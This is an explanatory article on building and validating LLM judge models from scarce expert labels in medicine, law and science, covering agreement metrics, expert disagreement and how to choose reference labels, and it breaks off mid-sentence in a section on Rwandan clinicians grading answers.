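# Training judge models from scarce expert labels in medicine, law and science

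## What is a judge model, and why are expert labels scarce?

A judge model is a language model that grades the output of another AI system, a practice known in machine learning as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The practice began with chatbots, where almost any reader can tell a helpful reply from a useless one. Answers in medicine, law and science are harder to judge because they can be fluent and plausible but wrong in a way that only a specialist notices. Developers therefore need specialists to set the judge's standard, but specialists can read only a small fraction of what the systems write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's documentation software alone drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week.

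### A clinic note and its judge

In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. An AI scribe, which is software that turns the recorded visit into a note for the patient's record, leaves that instruction out. Every sentence in the note may still be true, so a reader can find the omission only by comparing the note with the transcript of the visit. A judge model can make that comparison for every note.

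*Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of evaluators for such notes, describes a current design in which each criterion has its own judge. The judge receives the raw transcript and a list of clinical facts that another model extracted from it. Where the two conflict, the transcript takes priority. The judge goes through the note in pieces, such as sentences, and must quote the relevant passages before giving a verdict. The verdict comes with those quotations, a reason and a grade of clinical severity, so a clinician who doubts it can check the quoted lines.

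Teams usually want one number per note as well. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had a model mark each criterion of a rubric (a written list of criteria) between 0 and 1. The note's score is then the weighted average of the marks:

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the mark on a criterion and w is its weight. Consider a rubric with one criterion for the symptoms (weight 3), one for a change of medication (weight 3) and one for the emergency instruction (weight 4). A note that omits only the instruction scores 60. If the rubric lacked the third criterion, the same note would score 100. Adjusting the judge cannot fix this, because adjustment can make a judge apply its criteria more consistently but cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote down.

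Judge models are used for checks that require interpreting text, such as whether a note captured why a patient stopped taking a drug. A fixed rule can verify dose arithmetic without one.

### Forms of judging

A judge model can grade one output by itself, with a score or a label such as pass or fail (pointwise judging), or pick the better of two outputs for the same task (pairwise judging). *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found pointwise judging in 42 of 49 studies and pairwise judging in 7. One consideration in choosing between them is the number of verdicts needed, since grading 100 notes singly takes 100 verdicts, while comparing every note with every other takes 4,950.

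One argument for pairwise judging dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they put an absolute value on one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this finding as the starting point for its work with lawyers. But a preference shows only which of two things is better, not why, and the better of two notes may still be unsafe.

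Either form can use a rubric, which may be general or written for a single case. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave their judges a general rubric with nine attributes of a good summary of patient records, such as being accurate, thorough and succinct, eight of them scored on a five-point scale. Shah and colleagues had two clinicians write separate rubrics for each of 823 clinical cases.

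A judge can also receive a reference answer, which is an expert's own answer to the same task. In a second test, Croxford and colleagues gave the judge the diagnoses that medical annotators had listed for each patient, to use when grading the AI-written list. This works well where experts would all write much the same thing, but in much legal work their answers would differ, and the reference answer would be open to dispute.

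### What the expert labels are for

An expert label is one specialist's judgment of one output. Teams that build judge models use these labels in three ways. They create the judge by turning the labels into criteria, placing them in the prompt as examples, or training the model's weights on them. They test the judge by comparing its judgments with the labels. They also use the labels to correct the judge's scores. If a judge is too lenient, the team can measure by how much using expert labels on a random sample of cases, then adjust the total it reports for the rest.

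Developing and testing a judge both draw on the same limited supply of expert labels. Testing a judge on the cases used to develop it makes it look better than it is, so some labels must be held out for the test. Croxford and colleagues had physicians' scores for 200 summaries and used 160 for development and 40 for testing. Careless labels distort both the judge's criteria and the test used to check it, as noted in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model training.

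*RealICU* (2026), a benchmark built on intensive-care records, shows how a small set of expert labels can support a much larger one. Physicians agreed on labels for 930 stretches of patients' stays. The researchers measured a model evaluator against those labels and then had it label 11,862 stretches, about thirteen times as many.

### Why specialist labels are scarce

The small size of expert panels is the clearest sign of scarcity. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 had no expert validation at all, and the other 36 had a median of three expert validators. Only five studies had 20 or more, including HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded health conversations, which 262 physicians worked on. Six studies did not state their validators' qualifications.

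Each label also takes time. Physicians took about ten minutes to grade one summary with the instrument that Croxford and colleagues used, while the judge, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. The 51 lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a legal document against a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose between two, though some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as preferring the longer document. Pairwise choices can take much longer. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work across many occupations, each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average.

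Expert labeling takes even longer in the sciences. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 annotators wrote tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, drafted the grading criteria and graded three AI answers to each task. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, or roughly 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80. The paper also reports difficulty recruiting people such as physics PhDs with industry experience. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper. Its o3-mini judge graded an attempt for about $66.

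Experts' pay varies widely. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, paid physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Yang and colleagues valued the time of attorneys at partner law firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited by a data company at $125. At those rates, the lawyers' 242 hours were worth about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment, although many of them worked for free. Rates for Chinese legal material are far lower. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two experts with master's degrees $15 an hour. Validation by legal experts in *DLawBench* (2026), which covers Chinese and English material, cost about $40 to $60 an hour.

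Some projects pay experts by the item, and the sums can be small. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians $4 per case. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored answers to 50 legal tasks for about $221 in total. An AI developer can easily afford a few hundred dollars, so price per label alone cannot explain why expert labels are scarce. The harder limit is the supply of qualified experts' time, which does not grow with the budget the way computing does. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) makes this point by contrasting physician hours with GPU hours, which it calls elastic.

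Labeling uses up that supply quickly because experts disagree, so a trustworthy label takes more than one of them, and because each answer or report needs many labels. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted HealthBench to Japan. One specialist revised each case, two other physicians reviewed it and graded an AI answer to it, and a further group settled disputes. This produced 997 verdicts on 77 answers for testing a judge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, two annotators labeled each of 3,695 report-and-criterion pairs, with a third for disagreements, but the pairs came from only 12 reports. The benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost 27 cents a report and, judging by the total bill, graded about 2,300 reports.

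When the system under test changes, labels on its old outputs no longer describe it. Shah and colleagues evaluated seven versions of one AI scribe, with ten notes per case from each version, for a total of 57,610 notes. At ten minutes per note, a clinician would need about 9,600 hours to read them all once. Instead, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating rubrics, and a model applied the rubrics to every version. At $100 an hour, a clinician's rubric still cost about $29.50, compared with 2 cents for one that OpenAI's o3 wrote.

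Large sets of expert labels exist, but they are rare. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gathered 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas by spreading the work over thousands of people, which few hospitals or law firms could do.

### Measuring whether a judge matches the experts

The right measure depends on what the judge returns, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

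For scores on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than differences between raters. A value of 1 means that the raters give identical scores, and a value near 0 means that almost none of the variation comes from the outputs. *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* applied the one-way version to five medical experts. In that version, a judge that always scores one point too low reduces the coefficient. The coefficient is also usually higher for medians than for individual scores. Croxford and colleagues compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the judge.

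Rank correlation compares rankings using only the order of the scores, not their size. It runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse). Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.42 means that the rankings agree on 32 pairs and disagree on 13. Spearman's correlation uses the gap between each item's two ranks and penalizes large gaps more heavily. With only three items, swapping two neighbors lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.5.

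Most criteria call for a yes or a no, and here the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which judge and expert give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two raters who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa subtracts that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater says yes and no. In Hisada and colleagues' project, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.51. The judge in *LexRubric*, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of items, a kappa of 0.59. The correction is large because chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement in both cases.

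Neither number separates one type of error from the other. With unsafe notes as the chosen class, sensitivity is the share of unsafe notes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe notes that it leaves unflagged. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged notes that are unsafe. It is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for unsafe notes and the F1 for safe notes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Wang and colleagues use macro F1 in *ProfBench*.

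Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example that shows how much these measures can differ. Clinicians and a judge each label 100 notes as safe or unsafe, and they disagree on ten. The judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones.

Suppose first that 50 of the notes are unsafe. The judge catches 45 of them, so its sensitivity is 45/50, or 90%. The clinicians and the judge each call half the notes unsafe, so they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of notes by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

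Now suppose that only five notes are unsafe and the judge still misses five. Its sensitivity is then 0%, although agreement is still 90%. Each side now calls 95% of the notes safe, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which means the judge does slightly worse than it would by guessing at the same rate.

In the second part of the example, clinicians label five of 100 notes unsafe, and two judges each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. Judge A passes every note, including the five unsafe ones, while Judge B catches all five but also flags five safe notes.

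| Case | Unsafe notes | Missed | False alarms | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes common | 50 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe notes rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% | 95% | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Judge A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Judge B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Judge A is useless as a safeguard, but a report that gave only percent agreement would rank it equal to judge B. Judge B's sensitivity is based on only five unsafe notes, so one miss would have lowered it to 80%. Readers therefore need the counts as well as the percentages.

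## How far do experts agree with one another?

A team measuring a judge against experts has to decide which answer counts as the experts' answer, and qualified people often give different ones. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). In trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians diagnosing major depression had a kappa of just 0.28.

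Agreement looks similar in law and science. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training rated how well technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but works for any number of raters. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and a negative value is worse than chance. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

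### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench to study where such disagreement comes from. Physicians read health conversations and marked whether an AI's reply met a given criterion, one of 34 that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on. Each combination of conversation, reply and criterion is a case. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders.

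The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians guessing at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

The researchers then fitted a mixed model, a regression that divides the variation in the labels among its possible sources. The model starts from the average pass rate, about 76%, and adjusts for how lenient or strict each physician is and how easy or hard each criterion is to meet. The remaining variation is unexplained. If a few harsh graders caused most of the disagreement, the adjustments for physicians would be large.

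Physicians differed little in how strictly they graded. Physician identity explains 2.4% of the variance in the labels, so a typical physician's pass rate lies about 7 percentage points from the average. The identity of the criterion explains 15.8%, so a typical criterion's pass rate lies about 17 points from the average. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a team would gain little from finding and retraining its strict graders.

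The leftover 81.8% of the variance includes more than disagreement between physicians. The model has no adjustment for the individual case, so this share also includes real differences between replies that both physicians recognized. A rough correction using the disagreement rate implies that splits between physicians on the same case make up about 60% of the total variance, which is still the largest part.

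Very little predicts which cases experts will disagree on. The criterion being graded explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, much less than it explains of the variation in whether a reply passes. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates. The researchers also trained a classifier on simple features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one case where experts disagreed and one where they agreed, it would rank the first as more likely to cause disagreement 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used the full text did no better than guessing.

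The best clue to why graders disagreed came from a separate group of physicians, who tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where these physicians saw no uncertainty, and on 28.0% where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. Where the medicine itself was unsettled, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

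Genuine medical ambiguity makes no difference to how often physicians disagree, possibly because two physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good reply should admit it. Among HealthBench's groups of criteria, physicians disagreed least on those about hedging (19.2%) and most on those about seeking missing context (30.0%). Adding the missing context to questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much, since the tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

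Some of the remaining disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much. In another biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread a slide with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### How high can a judge score?

The physicians gave opposite labels on 22.5% of cases and agreed on the other 77.5%. A judge can match only one of two opposite labels, so even an ideal judge could match at most about 89% of the individual labels. That limit is higher than the rate of agreement between physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as a ceiling for the judge. A judge that always sided with the better-founded label could therefore agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another.

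HealthBench's judge, OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would have. Its macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709 overall, while macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. HealthBench also reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between models and physicians. These figures are for GPT-4.1, and later judges may do better.

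The choice of reference labels can change the result as much as the choice of judge. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the two grading physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. A judge that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would look better than a physician if compared with the 0.756, and worse if compared with the other two scores. The physicians score higher against the adjudicated labels partly because the adjudicators ruled only on disputes, so the verdicts the physicians agreed on became labels unchanged.

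*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians graded answers to 159 items, and the researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The benchmark's judge, the CEC Agent, passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average. The second criterion is too easy to meet in small studies, because fewer cases give a wider interval.

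Teams with far more labels can compare whole panels of experts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two independent groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions and found substantial but uneven agreement. It uses that agreement as the reference point for judge models.

### When the rubric is silent

A single agreement figure does not show where experts disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 judge models grade the same 15 exam answers. All of them used the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's essay. Under the rules, the grade depends on both whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable, and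 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good.

Three essays on company law reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The grading rules do not specify how serious such an omission is. Examiner A considered it fatal and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2. Examiners B and C considered it a minor gap in otherwise good reasoning and gave scores from 6 to 8.

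Three of the 15 essays account for most of the examiners' disagreement. Alpha among the examiners was 0.36 on all 15 essays but 0.73 without those three. The three judge models the researchers studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, had an alpha of 0.77 on all 15 essays and 0.79 on the remaining 12.

Most of the models took the same side of the dispute, so the 0.36 and the 0.77 alone do not show that the models were the more reliable graders. On the three essays, 22 of the 26 models averaged 5 points or more, close to examiners B and C, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near examiner A, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5, and its scores tracked A's poorly on the full set of essays. No model consistently reproduced A's reading, whatever its size, price or developer. The three main judges named the missing section every time they explained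 a score, so the models' disagreement with A did not come from overlooking the omission.

Two of the three examiners took the lenient view, so choosing a judge model for its agreement with the panel's average would reinforce that view. A model that graded like examiner A, who was stricter, would agree less with the average, and the team would reject it.

The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of three essays on one exam question. The strict reading comes from one examiner, so it could be common among Thai examiners or peculiar to this one. The 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones might behave differently.

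### Choosing the target

On one of the disputed essays, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 5.5. The model's error is about 0.2 points if the target is the examiners' mean score, but 1.5 points if it is their median.

| Target | Value | Error of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three examiners | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Median of the three | 7 | 1.5 |
| Examiner A alone | 1 | 4.5 |
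| Examiner C alone | 8 | 2.5 |
| All three scores | 1, 7, 8 | Falls in the gap between the two readings |

Measured against the mean, the judge looks almost perfect, yet no examiner thought that the essay deserved a middling score.

For yes-or-no labels, the simplest training target is the experts' majority vote. The experts don't have to meet, and voting corrects many individual mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But most HealthBench cases have only two graders, so there is no majority when they disagree.

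Voting also lets two experts who missed a problem overrule the one who found it. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of labeling errors outside medicine and law, suggests this risk is real. Two experts checked texts for contradictions separately, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% changed from "no contradiction" to "contradiction", so usually one expert had noticed something the other had missed.

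**Adjudicated label.** Discussion can rescue such a finding, which is the best argument for adjudication. For *ACORD* (2025), a collection of rated contract clauses, two experienced attorneys and a supervised student rated each item, and a panel of three to six experienced lawyers settled the disagreements. But adjudication takes up the most senior people's time, and the outcome may also reflect who is more senior or more stubborn.

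Adjudication can also erase the evidence of disagreement. For *MAUD* (2023), a merger-agreement dataset that took more than 10,000 hours of work, teams of three law students agreed on each label and an experienced lawyer reviewed it. The project did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement, so it can report only the reviewing lawyers' impression that they agreed with the students about 80% of the time.

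Labels from one named expert cost the least to collect and give the judge model a single standard. This approach makes sense when one person's decision is the standard, as when a medical director sets a hospital's documentation policy. Elsewhere, the result depends on which expert is chosen. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI auditor flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore changed with the urologist who served as the reference.

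Keeping the whole distribution of expert labels lets a team tell whether a judge model made a mistake or sided with a minority of experts. This takes many labels per case. If 90% of physicians would pass a reply, two physicians chosen at random will still split on it 18% of the time, so a team cannot tell from one split whether physicians nearly all agree or are evenly divided. Keeping every label also means counting careless mistakes as opinions. When a note must either enter the patient's record or go back for correction, someone still has to turn the distribution into a decision.

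### Errors and defensible differences

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend choosing the target separately for each criterion. A clinic note either includes the instruction to seek emergency care or omits it, so if two clinicians disagree, one has made an error, and adjudication should correct it. But clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so the team should keep their different labels and report where the judge falls within the clinicians' range. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want separate results for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they split, and a check on whether another defensible set of labels would change the conclusions.

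A team can tell which kind of disagreement it faces by having each expert point to the evidence for their label. An expert who overlooked a passage will usually change the label on seeing it. The Thai examiners probably would not have changed theirs, because they agreed that the conclusion was correct and that the citation was missing, and differed only over what the rules required. More discussion might have produced a compromise, but only the Bar Council could settle the matter, by amending its rules. Until it does, a judge model that follows either reading is applying the rules correctly.

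*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its method for creating judges, which the team tested on AI news reporting, not medicine or law. A senior expert settles each disputed item. If experts keep disagreeing over the same standard, the team rewrites its definition or changes its rating scale. If reasonable experts disagree more deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. The vote produces a usable label, but the team should record how close the vote was, or the judge's developers will treat an open question as settled.

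### Collecting labels that explain disagreement

*Thomson*, a technical report from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, includes a procedure for collecting expert labels. Its advice is based on the team's experience rather than a controlled experiment, but other studies are relevant to several of the steps.

The procedure starts with matching experts to cases by narrow specialty, because a cardiologist may not be qualified to label radiology cases, or a tax lawyer to label securities cases. Data from HealthBench do not clearly support this step. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading within their own specialty disagreed no less than others. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded, and they warn that such a crude measure could have missed a real effect.

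Next, the team checks its written instructions before any expert uses them. *Thomson* cites a review of instructions for human evaluators in language-processing research, which found that 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as ambiguous definitions, unclear scales or missing guidance on edge cases. A language model can draft the instructions, a person can revise them, and a model can then search for remaining flaws. This is far cheaper than having specialists find them.

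In the calibration round that follows, the experts independently label the same small batch, discuss their differences and revise the instructions. Calibration here concerns the experts, not the judge's scores. The batch should be varied and include many difficult cases, because easy ones reveal little about how people interpret the instructions. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four annotators classified the style of reasoning in court opinions, and the team calculated alpha weekly. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke each decision into guided questions, although practice may have helped too.

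Calibration can also suppress legitimate disagreement among experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues skipped it because they wanted to observe how examiners differ without coordination. The guidelines for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content-moderation benchmark, use calibration to establish when a rule applies and when a case should count as undetermined, without forcing agreement on ambiguous cases. The benchmark's agreement figures exclude the calibration examples because the annotators had already discussed them.

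In the main round, experts again label independently. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that they should not see one another's labels or the judge's score. The team then measures agreement and returns only the disputed cases for discussion, and a neutral expert named in advance decides any that remain unresolved. *Thomson* recommends using the reconciled labels as the target rather than a majority vote or one annotator's labels. Reconciling works well when the disagreement comes from an error, but it forces a single answer when more than one is defensible, so the team needs to keep the original labels too. Abou Mrad and colleagues also advise reviewing a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed, because two people can make the same mistake.

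Experts can also record why a case was hard. The annotators in *Modeling Legal Reasoning* could mark a label as low-confidence, which sent the passage to the whole team for discussion. Borgohain and Mariathas propose that physicians flag individual cases where context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous, since HealthBench's tags apply only to whole questions. They give even higher priority to showing some cases to the same physician twice, in separate sessions. If physicians often contradict themselves, averaging more labels per case will make the target more reliable. If they repeat their own verdicts but differ from one another, extra labels will mainly show how opinion is divided.

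## How closely do general-purpose judges match clinicians, lawyers and scientists?

The cheapest judge to build is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the task. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues ran an early test of such a judge in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024). They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answers in their own field, and GPT-4, the judge, did so in both fields.

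GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert in the field raised those figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

The gap between the judge and the experts is uncertain because the samples were small. Each field had 25 items, so four percentage points is one item, and the instruction to act as an expert may have had no effect. The judge's 68% agreement with the dietitians has a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 83%, which includes the dietitians' 75% agreement with each other. Questions about single qualities had even smaller samples. The judge agreed with the psychologists about which answer was clearer 70% of the time without the instruction and 40% with it, but on only about ten comparisons.

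The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short answers that a client could take in. GPT-4 and its percentages are long out of date, but later judges have also favored longer answers.

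### What the healthcare reviews found

Later figures are mostly higher. In the review of 134 healthcare studies by Li, Li and colleagues, median percent agreement between judge and experts was 83% (range 66% to 96%) across the 13 studies that reported it. Median Cohen's kappa was 0.78 (range 0.59 to 0.88) across 10 studies, and the median correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.69 (range 0.40 to 0.94) across 13.

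These medians are a poor guide to how a judge will do on a new task. Each comes from only about a tenth of the studies in the review, and teams whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish a figure. Nearly all the studies relied on prompting, but a few of the judges had been fine-tuned.

The highest and lowest agreement rates suggest that the task matters more than how recent the model is. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models in the review, had the lowest agreement, 66%, when judging whether the link between a biomedical term and a database entry was correct, too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. A group of older and mostly small models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) had the highest, 96%, when scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

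A judge's measured agreement with experts can also depend on how researchers calculate it. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%. In another, DeepSeek-V3 had 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59. Small changes to the material can also affect agreement. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78, but it fell to 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

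Li, Akhtar and colleagues sorted the results in their 49 studies by type of task. Agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, such as scoring a summary with an established instrument. It fell to 0.64 to 0.79 for semi-structured assessments and to 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

This decline is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret because the ranges mix different measures. The 0.47 is an intraclass correlation from MedHELM, a suite of medical tests in which a jury of models scored the answers, while the HealthBench figure in the same range is a macro F1. The review also gives a wider range, 0.47 to 0.90, for diagnostic reasoning.

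Experts agree less on complex reasoning too. MedHELM's clinicians had an intraclass correlation of only 0.43 with one another, slightly below the jury's 0.47 with them. A judge that scores 0.47 on such a task may therefore agree with clinicians as well as another clinician would, while a score of 0.80 on a documentation task may fall short of that standard. Judge-expert agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with one another on the same cases, which several recent studies report.

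### Where judges came close to physicians

Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) built *PanCanBench* from 282 real questions from patients and caregivers who had contacted a pancreatic cancer helpline. Oncology fellows (physicians training in cancer care) wrote a rubric for each question, for a total of 3,130 criteria. GPT-5 was the judge and gave each criterion either full points or none.

Two oncology fellows independently graded a held-out set of 40 questions with 424 criteria to test GPT-5 as a grader. GPT-5's average kappa with the two fellows was 0.528, and the fellows' kappa with each other was 0.518. The fellows had the higher F1, at 0.855 compared with 0.838 for GPT-5. These results suggest that GPT-5 graded about as a third fellow would have. However, the effective sample is smaller than 424 because criteria from the same question are not independent, and with only two fellows the human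 baseline is a rough estimate.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used a larger panel of ten physicians. Five language models completed 3,800 flashcards that German medical students use for exam revision, each a statement with one blank to fill. The physicians marked the completions correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's own answer on the screen as a guide. The comparison with nine judge models uses the 200 cards that all ten physicians graded.

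To compare the physicians with the judges, the team measured how well each physician's verdicts matched the majority verdict of the other nine. The average kappa across the ten physicians was 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 when compared with the majority of all ten. The physicians matched the majority on 88.3% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 87.8%.

This method avoids the common mistake of comparing the judge's kappa of 0.694 with the average kappa between two individual physicians, which was 0.612. That comparison would have made the judge look better than a physician.

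The other eight judges did worse. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, while the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.444 and 0.327. The cards were harder than average because the team mostly chose ones for which no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word. The team also ran the judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more computation.

Physicians could decline to grade an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined 13.7% of the time on the hardest cards and 2.7% on the easiest, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. The agreement figures exclude every case where someone declined, so they cannot show whether the judge was right to grade those answers.

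The most favorable result is for an even narrower question. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models decided whether particular facts were present in AI-written clinical summaries, and the reference was the majority verdict of seven physicians. For summaries from a system built on GPT-4o, the jury's kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury was no worse than one physician by the study's standard but was not shown to be better. For summaries from a system built on DeepSeek-R1, the difference was only 0.02.

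General-purpose judges also did well at checking facts against outside knowledge. Zhao and colleagues split answers into single claims and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check each one with web search, counting a claim as false only if both models rejected it. On 100 manually reviewed answers, the false positive rate was 5.8% and the false negative rate was 3.2%.

### Where they fell short

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) gave judges a broader task in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote 524 questions of the kind they would ask a clinician. Five language models and local clinicians answered them, producing about 3,000 answers. Six general practitioners from a district hospital, each with three to five years' experience, graded the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. They worked in two groups of three. In each group, two members scored independently,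 and the third led a discussion whenever their scores differed by more than a point.

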